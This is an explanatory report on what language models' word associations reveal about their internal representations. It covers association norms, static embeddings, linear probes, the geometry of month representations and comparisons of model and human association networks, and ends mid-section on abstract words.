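# What a language model's word associations reveal about its internal representations

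## What word associations are and what they are said to show

In a word association task, a respondent sees one word, the cue, and replies with another, the response. Psychologists have long used the task to study how people organise the meanings of words in memory. Researchers have recently also given it to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

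*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compares the first responses of about 100 people with those of three openly available models, each prompted 100 times. For the cue "beach", for example, "sand" made up 47% of the human responses, 49% of those from Mistral-7B, 31% from Llama-3.1-8B and 100% from Qwen2.5-32B. People gave 30 different responses to this cue, Mistral 17, Llama 4 and Qwen 1. Mistral's responses to "beach" were therefore the most similar to the human ones.

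When a person is given the word "beach" and answers "sand", the usual explanation is that the two words lie close together in that person's memory. Similarly, something inside a language model might place the two words close together, and its answer might reflect that arrangement. But the words also often appear together in text, and a system might answer "sand" from that fact alone, with very little internal structure. How well the answers support a conclusion about the internal arrangement depends on exactly what the conclusion is.

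### Why psychologists collect associations

Nobody can inspect the meaning of "dog" in a person's memory, so psychologists infer it from the words people give in response to a cue. A single response is weak evidence because it may depend on the person's mood, so psychologists give the same cues to many people and count the responses. For example, "dog" might draw "cat" 40 times, "bark" 15 times and "leash" 10 times. If "puppy" draws many of the same responses in similar proportions, psychologists infer that "dog" and "puppy" are close in meaning, even if no one ever answered "puppy" to "dog". Comparing every pair of cues in this way produces what *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls "an approximate map of an otherwise unobserved semantic system".

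The largest English collection of this kind is the Small World of Words. Between 2011 and 2018, more than 90,000 volunteers each saw 14 to 18 cues on a website and typed the first three words that came to mind for each. The resulting norms (tables of typical responses) cover over 12,000 cues, with 100 participants for each. A few cues get the same response from nearly everyone. For example, 85% of first responses to "brewery" are "beer". Responses to most cues vary far more. Rodriguez and colleagues counted an average of between 38 and 39 different first responses per cue.

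The older University of South Florida norms contain single responses to some 5,000 cues from over 6,000 people. *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* builds on these norms and treats them as "a proxy of the actual structure of semantic memory", as the field generally does.

There is decent support for reading word associations that way. Similarities computed from the Small World of Words correlate at about 0.81 with people's direct ratings of how related two words are, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method behind that figure also counts indirect links, through the neighbours of neighbours; simple overlap between responses reaches 0.64. Some psychologists are less impressed by this, because a person rating how related "dog" and "leash" are may run through the same associations that an association task would elicit. The correlation would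 then compare one behaviour with another without testing either against memory itself. Apart from brain imaging, psychologists have little besides behaviour to check associations against.

The check is possible with a language model because a researcher who has the model can record every number it computes. Schiekiera and colleagues collected word associations from eight models and compared them with the numbers computed inside each model.

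A hundred human responses still come from a hundred people, whereas a hundred responses from Mistral come from one fixed system sampled repeatedly with some randomness. Rodriguez and colleagues use the repeated prompts to approximate the model's probabilities over its likeliest responses. So the 47% for "sand" is the share of people who gave that response, while the 49% approximates the probability that Mistral gives it.

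### Vectors, hidden states and probes

A vector is a list of numbers. Researchers mostly compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, "dog" is (3, 4) and "cat" is (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "violin" is (4, −3), its products with "dog" add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling "dog" to (6, 8) changes neither result because only direction counts, which is useful for association data. A row of response counts is also a vector, so the same formula can compare two cues by their responses or two words by the numbers inside a model.

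Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that 97% of the names in a large set of places and historical figures take up more than one token in the model Pythia-2.8B. Each token starts out as a vector and passes through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the vector using the tokens that came before. The vector for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a one-token word like "dog" has no single hidden state. It has 32 in one sentence and a different 32 in another. A researcher therefore has to choose a text to put the word in, a layer to read, and a way to handle words of several tokens, such as averaging the tokens' hidden states or using only the last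 one.

Static embeddings, which are older and simpler, give each word one vector that stays the same wherever the word appears. The vectors are learned from co-occurrence, meaning how often words appear near each other in a body of text. A widely used set called GloVe has 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words, computed from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In Barenholtz's example, "sharp" has the same static vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", while a language model can give it a different hidden state in each. The individual numbers have no labels. Grand, a researcher interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022), says of the hundreds of dimensions that "we have no idea what any dimension means".

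To find out whether such a vector contains a particular piece of information, researchers train a simple model called a probe. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. To probe for latitude, a researcher takes the hidden states for several thousand place names, adjusts the weights until the sums come close to the true latitudes, and then tests those weights on places left out of the fitting. If the predictions are good, latitude can be recovered from the hidden states, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it. The same procedure also works outside language models, on static embeddings.

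### Five claims

People who say that associations "reveal" a model's internal representations may have any of at least five things in mind.

1. *Resemblance*: the answers look knowledgeable. A model answers "sand" to "beach", much as people do.
2. *Correspondence*: the answers match the hidden states. A model gives similar responses to "dog" and "wolf", and its hidden states for the two words are also similar.
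3. *Specificity*: the match exceeds what text statistics and other models predict. One model links "dog" and "wolf" more tightly than other models do, and its hidden states show the same peculiarity.
4. *Use*: the structure drives behaviour. A researcher shifts the hidden state for "dog" towards the one for "wolf", and the model starts answering "howl" where it used to answer "leash".
5. *Content*: the structure represents the world or a state, beyond word relations. The hidden states track the size of the animal, say, even in a passage whose wording points the other way.

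The list and its order are specific to this report, not an established scheme. They are useful because each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

A program's word associations can closely resemble people's without corresponding to how it represents words internally. For example, a program could store the Small World of Words tables and answer each cue by drawing from the recorded responses in proportion to how often people gave them. Internally, it might identify each cue only by its alphabetical position, which would put "beach" near "bead" and far from "coast".

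A model's word associations can correspond to its hidden states simply because both reflect the text it learned from. English sentences about dogs are a lot like English sentences about wolves, so almost any system that learns from English will tend to treat the two words alike, in its answers and in its hidden states. Schiekiera and colleagues measured the correspondence for 5,000 nouns using two tasks. In free association, the model produces whatever words come to mind for a cue, and in forced choice, it picks the two most related words from a list of 16. For each task, they computed how similar every pair of cues was, based on the responses, and correlated those similarities with the similarities between hidden states. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. But the averaged hidden-state similarities of the other seven models correlated with those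 of the model under study at 0.74, so they predicted its internal similarities better than its own answers did. Adding the model's forced-choice answers to a prediction that already included the other models and two text-based baselines raised the explained variance by about two percentage points, which suggests that the answers carry a small amount of information specific to that model.

Even a very specific match between a model's word associations and its internal representations would not show whether the model uses those representations to produce its answers. Suppose an oddity in the training text gave one model an unusual link between two words. The oddity could leave a trace in a middle layer but shape the model's answers through another path in the network, so that erasing the trace would change no answers. Schiekiera and colleagues say that their analyses are correlational, and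 they propose altering or removing particular activations to see whether the model's choices shift as predicted.

Successful interventions can show that a model uses a direction, but it is harder to show what the direction represents. Barenholtz discusses work by Tagliabue and colleagues, who extracted a "pain direction" from the hidden states of 25 models. Adding the direction to a model's activations led it to produce first-person expressions of worthlessness and failure, which is evidence that the model uses it. But the direction also promotes words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". A group of words that often appear together in text could affect the output in the same way, whether or not anything in the model represents pain.

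An item low on the list can fail without every item above it failing too. For example, an arrangement of words that every language model shares is not specific to any of them, but it may still drive each model's behaviour. A model could also have content without use if it contained an accurate map of Europe that it never used.

### Two routes to a model's internals

Word associations enter these arguments from two directions, and they do opposite work in each.

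The first route is to infer a model's internals from its answers. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, describe a recent shift towards prompting models with psychological tasks and using the output "to make inferences about the knowledge encoded in their embedding space". Like others before them, they call this machine psychology. The method needs no access to hidden states, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret, and the results can be compared with decades of human data. Abramski, Improta and colleagues concede that outputs can be highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Since the associations are the evidence on this route, it is easy to state a conclusion about internals when the data concern answers. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, found that responses from people and models relate to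 their cues in similar ways as regards word frequency and concreteness. They take this to suggest that the models "have effectively internalized certain lexical mechanisms underlying word associations". They may have, but the comparison directly supports only a resemblance between the models' answers and people's.

The second route starts from the model's hidden states. A researcher decodes something from them with a probe and then argues about what they represent. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the Llama-2 models' hidden states to predict the rough coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, and described what they found as "the basic ingredients of a world model". Here word associations are the rival explanation. As Barenholtz points out, places in one region share a vocabulary of language, culture and weather, and writers describe historical figures in the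 vocabulary of their eras. A model that had learned only which words go together would therefore give neighbouring towns similar hidden states, and a probe could read off approximate coordinates even if the model had no map. Barenholtz tested this with static embeddings and recovered half or somewhat more of the variation in place coordinates. Llama-2 does considerably better. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot by itself show that language models have models of the world, not that they lack them.

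"Word association" means a response that a person or model gave to a cue in the first route, and co-occurrence in text in the second. The two meanings overlap only partly. In the Small World of Words, how often people give a word as a response correlates only moderately (0.54) with how often the word occurs in ordinary language.

Co-occurrence can also produce orderly patterns. Language models arrange the twelve months in a circle, which *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes to regularities in how months appear together in text.

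## What word counts alone produce: a vocabulary test and the circle of months

Some programs learn about words only by counting where they occur in text. Anyone can follow every step from the text to the answer, so we know exactly what such a program contains. This makes these programs useful for seeing how knowledgeable a program's answers can look, and how orderly its internal arrangement of words can become, when it learns only from co-occurrence.

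### A vocabulary test for a counting program

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) turns a collection of texts into one vector per word. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) used it to study how people learn so many words from so little exposure. Schoolchildren learn about 10 to 15 words a day, mostly through reading, yet experiments suggest that they learn only two or three of the words they read in a day. Landauer and Dumais ran LSA on an encyclopedia for young students in four steps.

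1. *Counting.* They took up to 2,000 characters from each of 30,473 articles and built a table with a column for each of these passages and a row for each of 60,768 words. A cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage.
2. *Reweighting.* They replaced each count with ln(1 + count), so that nine occurrences weigh about 3.3 times as much as one. Then they divided by the word's entropy, which is high for words that turn up evenly across many passages. A word that occurs once in each of 1,000 passages has about ten times the entropy of a word that occurs once in each of two, so its cells end up a tenth as large.
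3. *Compressing.* Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of matrix algebra, breaks the table down into a sum of simple patterns and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. Landauer and Dumais kept the top 300. Each word then had a vector of 300 numbers in place of a row of 30,473.
4. *Comparing.* The similarity of two words is the cosine between their vectors.

The results depend on the third step, and Landauer and Dumais explain why with an example about three houses. Jack estimates that house A is 5 units from house B and 5 from house C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. But all three houses stand on one straight road, so the two shorter distances should add up to the longest. A reasonable compromise is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Fitting the houses into fewer dimensions uses each estimate to correct the others. Something similar happens with words. "Gears" and "brakes"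 may rarely occur in the same passage, but both occur with "cars", and a program that has only 300 numbers for each word will tend to give them similar vectors.

The test consisted of 80 retired synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and LSA picked the alternative with the highest cosine to the word. (Six questions needed a word that the encyclopedia lacked, and LSA got a quarter of a point for each.) LSA scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. A large sample of applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 51.6, or 64.5%. LSA's cosines for the wrong alternatives correlated at 0.44 with how often the applicants chose them, so its mistakes were somewhat like theirs.

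After a correction for guessing, LSA scores 52.5%. The same reweighted table scores 16% without compression and 13% when compressed to only two or three dimensions. Landauer and Dumais found the best number of dimensions by trying many on the test itself, which inflates the result a little, but scores stayed between 45% and 53% over a fairly broad range around 300 dimensions.

They also estimated how much LSA learns about words that a passage does not contain. They replaced some of the test words with nonsense words in a varying number of passages, varied the number of other passages, and fitted a curve to the results. Extrapolated to a seventh grader's reading, the curve gives a vocabulary gain per paragraph of about 0.05 words that appear in the paragraph and 0.15 words that do not. At 50 paragraphs a day, the total is ten words a day, three quarters of them learned from paragraphs that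 do not contain them. That is close to the rate at which children learn words, but the estimate depends on many assumptions about what children read.

The main objection to LSA is that it ignores word order and has no contact with the world. It treats a passage as a "bag of words", so it represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. Landauer and Dumais expected some readers to dismiss its achievements as a "statistical mirage". They reply that people, too, learn most words mainly from other words. Plenty of well-read adults know that the Buddha sat under a banyan tree but have only a vague idea of what a banyan is. If a few words connect to experience, the rest can get their meaning through their relations to those few. Pictures could also serve as extra columns in the table, so that "rabbit" would become similar to scenes with rabbits. They count the lack of word order as a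 handicap that LSA overcame.

The reply about word order is fair for this test, since synonym questions concern single words. The reply about the world is less convincing, because a reader who meets "banyan" in a book already knows what a tree is, while none of LSA's words connect to anything outside the text, and the pictures were only a proposal. Landauer and Dumais accept that its words refer only to other words and passages. They also offer a more cautious reading of the result that is hard to dispute, which is that the statistics of how people use words contain much of the information needed for an ordinary vocabulary test.

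LSA is a useful benchmark for the five claims. Its answers look knowledgeable, so resemblance holds. It computes those answers directly from its vectors, so correspondence and use hold by construction. But it contains only text statistics, and whether it represents anything in the world is debatable. Evidence for resemblance, correspondence and use in a larger model therefore does not by itself show that the model has more than LSA had.

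### From counts to word vectors

Raw counts are a poor measure of association because common words occur with everything. The usual remedy, as the textbook chapter *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* explains, is to ask how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, with "ski" in 100 of them and "December" in 400. If the two words were unrelated, they would share about 100 × 400 / 10,000 = 4 passages. If they actually share 16, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2. The word "the" occurs in 9,000 passages and shares 90 with "ski", far more than "December" does, but chance alone would give 90, so the PMI is 0. "August" occurs in 400 passages and shares only one with "ski", so the ratio is 1/4 and the PMI is −2. Positive PMI, or PPMI, replaces negative values with 0, partly because low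 counts are unreliable and a count of zero would give minus infinity. Landauer and Dumais remark that their uncompressed table, which scored 16%, behaves much like a mutual-information analysis.

Like LSA, the later static embeddings word2vec and GloVe compress tables of counts. Word2vec, a method from 2013, does this without building a table. It moves through a text, pulling each word's vector towards those of its neighbours and pushing it away from those of randomly chosen words. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that a standard version of this training amounts to compressing a table of PMI values, all shifted by the same constant. GloVe fits its vectors directly to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. Vectors from all three methods can capture social stereotypes and the rough positions of cities, as well as synonyms.

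### Why the months form a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from a regularity in such a table. In English Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December.

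An example with invented strengths shows how a circle follows. Each month has strength 3 with itself, 2 with months one step away, 1 with months two steps away and 0 with the rest. In a table of these strengths, the row for January, reading from January to December, is 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Each later month's row is the previous row moved one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix.

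An embedding method compresses the table by finding its eigenvectors. Multiplying the table by a pattern of twelve values, one per month, gives each month a new value equal to 3 times its old value, plus 2 times the sum of its neighbours' values, plus the sum of the values two months away. If every new value is the old one times the same number, the pattern is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue.

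The simplest pattern gives every month the value 1. Each new value is then 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the eigenvalue is 9. A wave that rises and falls once a year follows the cosines of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, with 1 for January, 0.866 for February, 0.5 for March, 0 for April and −1 for July. The new value for January is 3 × 1 + 2 × (0.866 + 0.866) + (0.5 + 0.5) = 7.46. For February it is 3 × 0.866 + 2 × (1 + 0.5) + (0.866 + 0) = 6.46, which is also 7.46 times the old value. The same holds for every month because the rows are identical apart from the shift, so the eigenvalue is 7.46. For the same reason, a wave that peaks in any other month, such as April, has the same eigenvalue. In general, a wave with *k* cycles a year has the eigenvalue 3 + 4 cos(30° × *k*) + 2 cos(60° × *k*).

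| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns | Share of the differences between months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 7.46 | 2 | 55% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4% |

The flat pattern gives every month the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them, and researchers remove it by subtracting the average vector before plotting. The strongest patterns left are the two yearly waves. If the January wave gives each month's horizontal coordinate and the April wave gives its vertical one, January lands at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The other months fall between them at steps of 30°, forming a circle in calendar order. The circle requires only that, in the text, the association between months weakens with distance and December is as close to January as any other neighbours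 are to each other.

Adding a wave with two cycles a year as a third dimension bends the circle out of its plane, so the months lie along a saddle-shaped curve, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also reports a ripple in the third dimension for months. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open curve for them. The vectors from Wikipedia follow that curve except for kinks around the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that their dates break the regular pattern.

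These proofs concern static embeddings. To see whether the pattern carries over to a language model, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The months again form a circle in calendar order along the two main directions of variation. The plots appear to match the theory well, but for months they tested only this language model and did not quantify the fit. Unlike a static embedding, Gemma's representation of "May" changes with context. In the static embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle because most of its occurrences are the verb. It is also out of place in Gemma when the prompt contains only the month, but with the longer prompt it moves towards the circle from layer to layer.

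### The circle without the month pairs

If the circle came from writers mentioning neighbouring months together, removing those mentions ought to destroy it. The abstract of the paper describes such a test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. The experiment itself edits the table: Karkada and colleagues set the cell for every pair of months to the value that chance would give. A sentence containing "December" and "January" therefore no longer links the two, but it still counts towards the link between "December" and "snow". (They cite an earlier experiment on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", in which researchers did delete the sentences and the analogies survived.)

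The months still formed a circle in the right order when the vectors came from the edited table, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 numbers per vector. The similarities between the months' vectors even came close to the original values that the edit had removed.

Compression fills the gap the same way it linked "gears" to "brakes". Suppose December and January both score 2 with "ski" and −1 with "beach", while August scores −1 and 2. Multiplying the scores and adding them up gives 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5 for December with January, and −2 − 2 = −4 for December with August. Which months belong together can therefore be inferred from the other words, even though the cells linking the months are blank. Vectors with as many numbers as the vocabulary has words could simply store the blanks, but shorter vectors have to be built from patterns that many words share.

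Karkada and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to the time of year, which they treat as a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in the table. In their model, each seasonal word has a peak date and becomes less common away from it. Averaged over the year, two words then occur together more or less often than chance by an amount that depends only on the gap between their peak dates. This yields a circulant table for all seasonal words, and its eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. Blanking the months affects only 144 cells, which matters less as the number of seasonal words increases.

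Karkada and colleagues checked this by building vectors from a much smaller table, with only the months and a few helper words, and again with the month pairs blanked. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. They had favoured the result by selecting helper words whose vectors lined up closely with those of the months, though randomly chosen words also helped, more slowly.

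The circle of months is "mere association" if the phrase means that a system learned everything it has from which words occur together. People often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean that words such as December and January are close because writers mention them together. The experiment rules that out as the full explanation. Many words vary with the time of year because the seasons shape what people write about, and compression recovers the order of the months from all of them at once. A structure can therefore come entirely from co-occurrence and still match something in the world.

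Even so, the match is limited. These counts don't record which word comes first, so the circle puts February between January and March but doesn't show which way the year runs. And in a static embedding, "December" stays near "ski" even in a story about a summer in Sydney. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding", and give the arrangement of colour words in a wheel as their example. That seems too strong if the geometry is the only evidence, since tables of counts produce the same kind of geometry.

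### What a language model does with its circle

A language model can arrange the months in a circle without using the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model has the circle at the word "August", but at the end of the question, where it works out the answer, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 rather than moving halfway round the circle. It converts 14 into February only later.

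The evidence comes from interventions. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the hidden state at layer 18 from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then answered with the sum from the month question, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and it never answered with a month. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. A circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25, after the addition. These results cover one model and one kind of question, and the circle may well matter for other tasks. But the model does the main calculation for this task without the circle, even though this is the task for which the circle seems best suited.

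The weekdays also form a circle in language models, but the stretch between Monday and Tuesday does not seem to represent late Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, by moving the hidden state of a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, which suggests seven separate states. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted the hidden state by at most 6.3° along the circle, about as much as adding "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. In more than 30,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the hidden states gathered around the seven days and left the space between them empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate points and is not continuous. This is roughly what one would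 expect if the circle came from relations among seven words.

### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the explanation beyond circles in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They start from any symmetry of a co-occurrence table, meaning any way of swapping the words that leaves the numbers the same, such as moving every month forward by one. They prove that the symmetry determines the basic patterns from which the embedding is built, as it did the waves for months, while the text determines only how strong each pattern is. For the months of the year, they recover the known result. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the predicted positions match those computed from the counts with an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffle the labels.

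The second case uses counts of how often the 24 major and minor chords occur close together in 371 Bach chorales. Moving all the chords up by the same interval leaves these counts roughly unchanged, and so does inversion, which turns the chords upside down and swaps major with minor. A table in which both symmetries are exact captures 82% of the variation in the real one, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. The main pair is the circle of fifths, the textbook arrangement that puts C between F and G. The predictions match the vectors from the Bach chorales with a cosine of 0.98, and the hidden states of ChordBERT, a small neural network for chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91.

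The third case bears more directly on large language models, but the evidence for it is weaker. Other researchers had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, much as they appear in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts this sphere and a series of finer patterns, similar to the faster waves around a circle. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the expected order in five of the seven models they examined. However, they used similarities between hidden states instead of co-occurrence counts, so their result shows that the hidden states reflect the true angles, but not that word counts are the cause.

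Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence tracked the angles in the sky. All four were observing guides. Vectors computed from their 131,000 words gave positions for the objects that had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the hidden states of Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models. Selecting the books this way favours a positive result, and the much larger Wikipedia sample showed no such relation, because most of the names also have other meanings there. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would close the gap to Mistral, and they think it very plausible that a model of that size was trained on that much.

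## Free associations collected from language models

Outsiders cannot trace a commercial language model's answers to their source, as they can with a table of word counts. Several research groups have therefore used psychologists' free-association method on language models.

### The LLM World of Words

Abramski and colleagues modelled their collection, the LLM World of Words, on the Small World of Words so that researchers could compare the two cue by cue. They gave the same 12,282 cues to three models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted each model for the first three words associated with the input word, as short as possible and with no other text, and included one example, "sea", with the answer "water, beach, sun". Each model received the prompt 100 times per cue, to match the 100 people in the human norms, and produced over three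 million responses.

Abramski and colleagues then corrected spellings, made plural nouns singular and dropped responses that repeated the cue, which left 11,545 cues. Some nonsensical responses remained, such as one person's "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations". Mistral often produced "input" or "output", which make sense as responses to "feedback" but not to "monkey".

To build a network, they linked each cue to its responses and gave each link a weight. If "dog" gets the response "cat" 20 times and "cat" gets the response "dog" 25 times, the link between them has weight 25. They removed links with a weight of 1, words missing from the dictionary database WordNet, and any words no longer connected to the main network.

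| Network | Different responses | Links after filtering | Human links it contains | Its links that are also human | Correlation with reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 317,344 | – | – | −0.626 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 199,103 | 31% | 49% | −0.615 |
| Llama | 105,367 | 546,866 | 30% | 19% | −0.614 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 64,599 | 16% | 76% | −0.662 |

The percentages cover only links between words that both networks contain. Haiku gave few distinct responses, but most of its links also appear in the human network. Llama gave almost as many distinct responses as people did, and four fifths of its links are absent from the human network.

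### A simulated priming test

People recognise "nurse" as an English word faster just after reading "doctor" than just after reading "doctrine". Psychologists call this semantic priming, and a common explanation is that activation spreads through memory from a word to its neighbours. Abramski and colleagues simulated this in all four networks. ("Activation" here is a number that the simulation attaches to a word in the network. It has nothing to do with the activations inside a language model.)

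Suppose "doctor" starts with 100 units of activation, keeps half and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links. If its only links are to "nurse", with weight 30, and "hospital", with weight 20, then "nurse" receives 30 units and "hospital" 20. In the next step, "hospital" passes on half of its units, some of them to "nurse". After many steps, the simulation records how much activation "nurse" has, correcting for the extra activation that words collect when they have many connections.

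The test used 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, such as "reef" and "snob" for "coral". The reaction times came from an earlier experiment with people. In every network, the related primes sent more activation to the targets than the unrelated primes did, with effect sizes from 0.859 to 0.870. People had also tended to respond faster to the targets that received more activation, as the correlations in the table show. Abramski and colleagues take these results to demonstrate that the datasets are valid.

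The test is too easy to show much. With 50 pairs, the usual formula for this effect size cannot give more than 0.870, which a network reaches when every target is closer to its related prime than to its unrelated one. All four networks are at or just below that maximum, so the test can hardly distinguish them. The effect size for the human reaction times is also 0.87, so the targets were clear cases for people too. Haiku's network, which lacks 84% of the human links, predicts the reaction times slightly better than the human network does. A network can apparently pass by doing little more than placing "coral" closer to "reef" than to "snob".

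### Do the networks represent what the models know?

Abramski and colleagues write that the networks "represent the conceptual knowledge possessed by humans and LLMs". This is true and useful if it means that a network summarises what a model tends to answer. They offer the norms mainly for studying implicit bias, and some questions about bias are about the answers themselves.

The priming result does not by itself support a claim about the models' internals, because Abramski and colleagues did not examine hidden states. They built a network from the models' answers, and activation spread through that network, not through Mistral or Llama. A program that drew its answers from the Small World of Words tables would also pass the priming test, with the highest possible effect size.

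Researchers have good practical reasons to study word responses instead of hidden states. Combining a word's many hidden states into one vector can distort the similarities between words. Hidden states are also hard to compare across models with different architectures, let alone with people, whereas word responses have the same format for everyone. But these advantages don't show that word responses can substitute for hidden states.

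### How closely the responses match people's

Models are good at giving the most common human responses but much worse at reproducing the whole range. Rodriguez and colleagues measured both for 490 cues. Their typicality score is how many standard deviations a response's share of the human answers is above the average share for that cue. For example, if 43 of 100 people answer "sand" and the other 57 divide evenly among 19 other words, "sand" scores 4.4, each of the other words scores −0.2, and a word nobody gave scores −0.6. A program that always answered "sand" would average 4.4, compared with 1.7 for the 100 people.

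People's answers to the real cues average 1.67 for how typical they are of human responses. With the standard amount of randomness, Mistral averages 1.50, Llama 1.81 and Qwen 2.56. Qwen scores higher than people do because it nearly always gives the same popular answer to a cue, with an average of only 1.4 different first responses per cue. Rodriguez and colleagues liken it to a single prototypical person. They also report that in 2025 Xiao and colleagues found reduced variety in two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, even though relatedness scores computed from those models' networks agreed with human judgements nearly as well as scores from the human network.

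Two sets of associations can also be compared by how well they predict something else about the words. Zhang and Ma (2026) did this with the LLM World of Words in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They predicted how pleasant people find a word by averaging the pleasantness ratings of the words with the most similar responses. Over 8,725 words, the predictions correlated with the true ratings at 0.86 with human associations, 0.81 with Mistral's, 0.80 with Haiku's and 0.77 with Llama's. Human associations also did better for concreteness (0.86, against 0.78 to 0.83) and for two other kinds of rating. The models' responses evidently contain most, but not all, of the information needed for these predictions.

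Zhang and Ma conclude that the models cover much of the same ground "without representing it as humans do". This conclusion goes as far beyond the evidence as the statement about conceptual knowledge does, but in the opposite direction. They compared responses, which can differ for reasons that have little to do with representation, such as the settings used to collect them.

Static embeddings are a useful baseline for language models' word associations. *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared five sets of static embeddings with three prompted language models on five tasks. For the embeddings, the answer was the word or pair with the highest cosine similarity.

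| Task | Static embeddings | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the commonest human response from three words | 77.9–83.3% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| Give the commonest human response with no list | 4.6–5.8% | 30.1% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Find the word that links five cues | 16.3–24.1% | 35.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Choose the most related pair among three words | 60.5–69.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
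| The same with remotely related words | 62.0–66.0% | 63.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |

The language models do much better than the embeddings at producing a word, but the embeddings do as well or better at pairing words. Part of the large gap in the second row probably comes from the method. The embeddings had to rank more than 100,000 word forms, and the nearest vector to a word often belongs to its plural or a variant spelling, which few people would give as an association. Song and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarities and prompts are different kinds of test, and that this may explain some of the differences.

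Abstract words produce the least human-like results. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a property-generation task, in which the respondent sees a noun such as "justice" and lists four properties, situations or associations that come to mind. A language model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal association. For each category, they correlated the share of the models' answers with the share of people's answers across 293 abstract nouns. To score well on emotions, for example, a model has to give emotional answers to the same nouns that people do.

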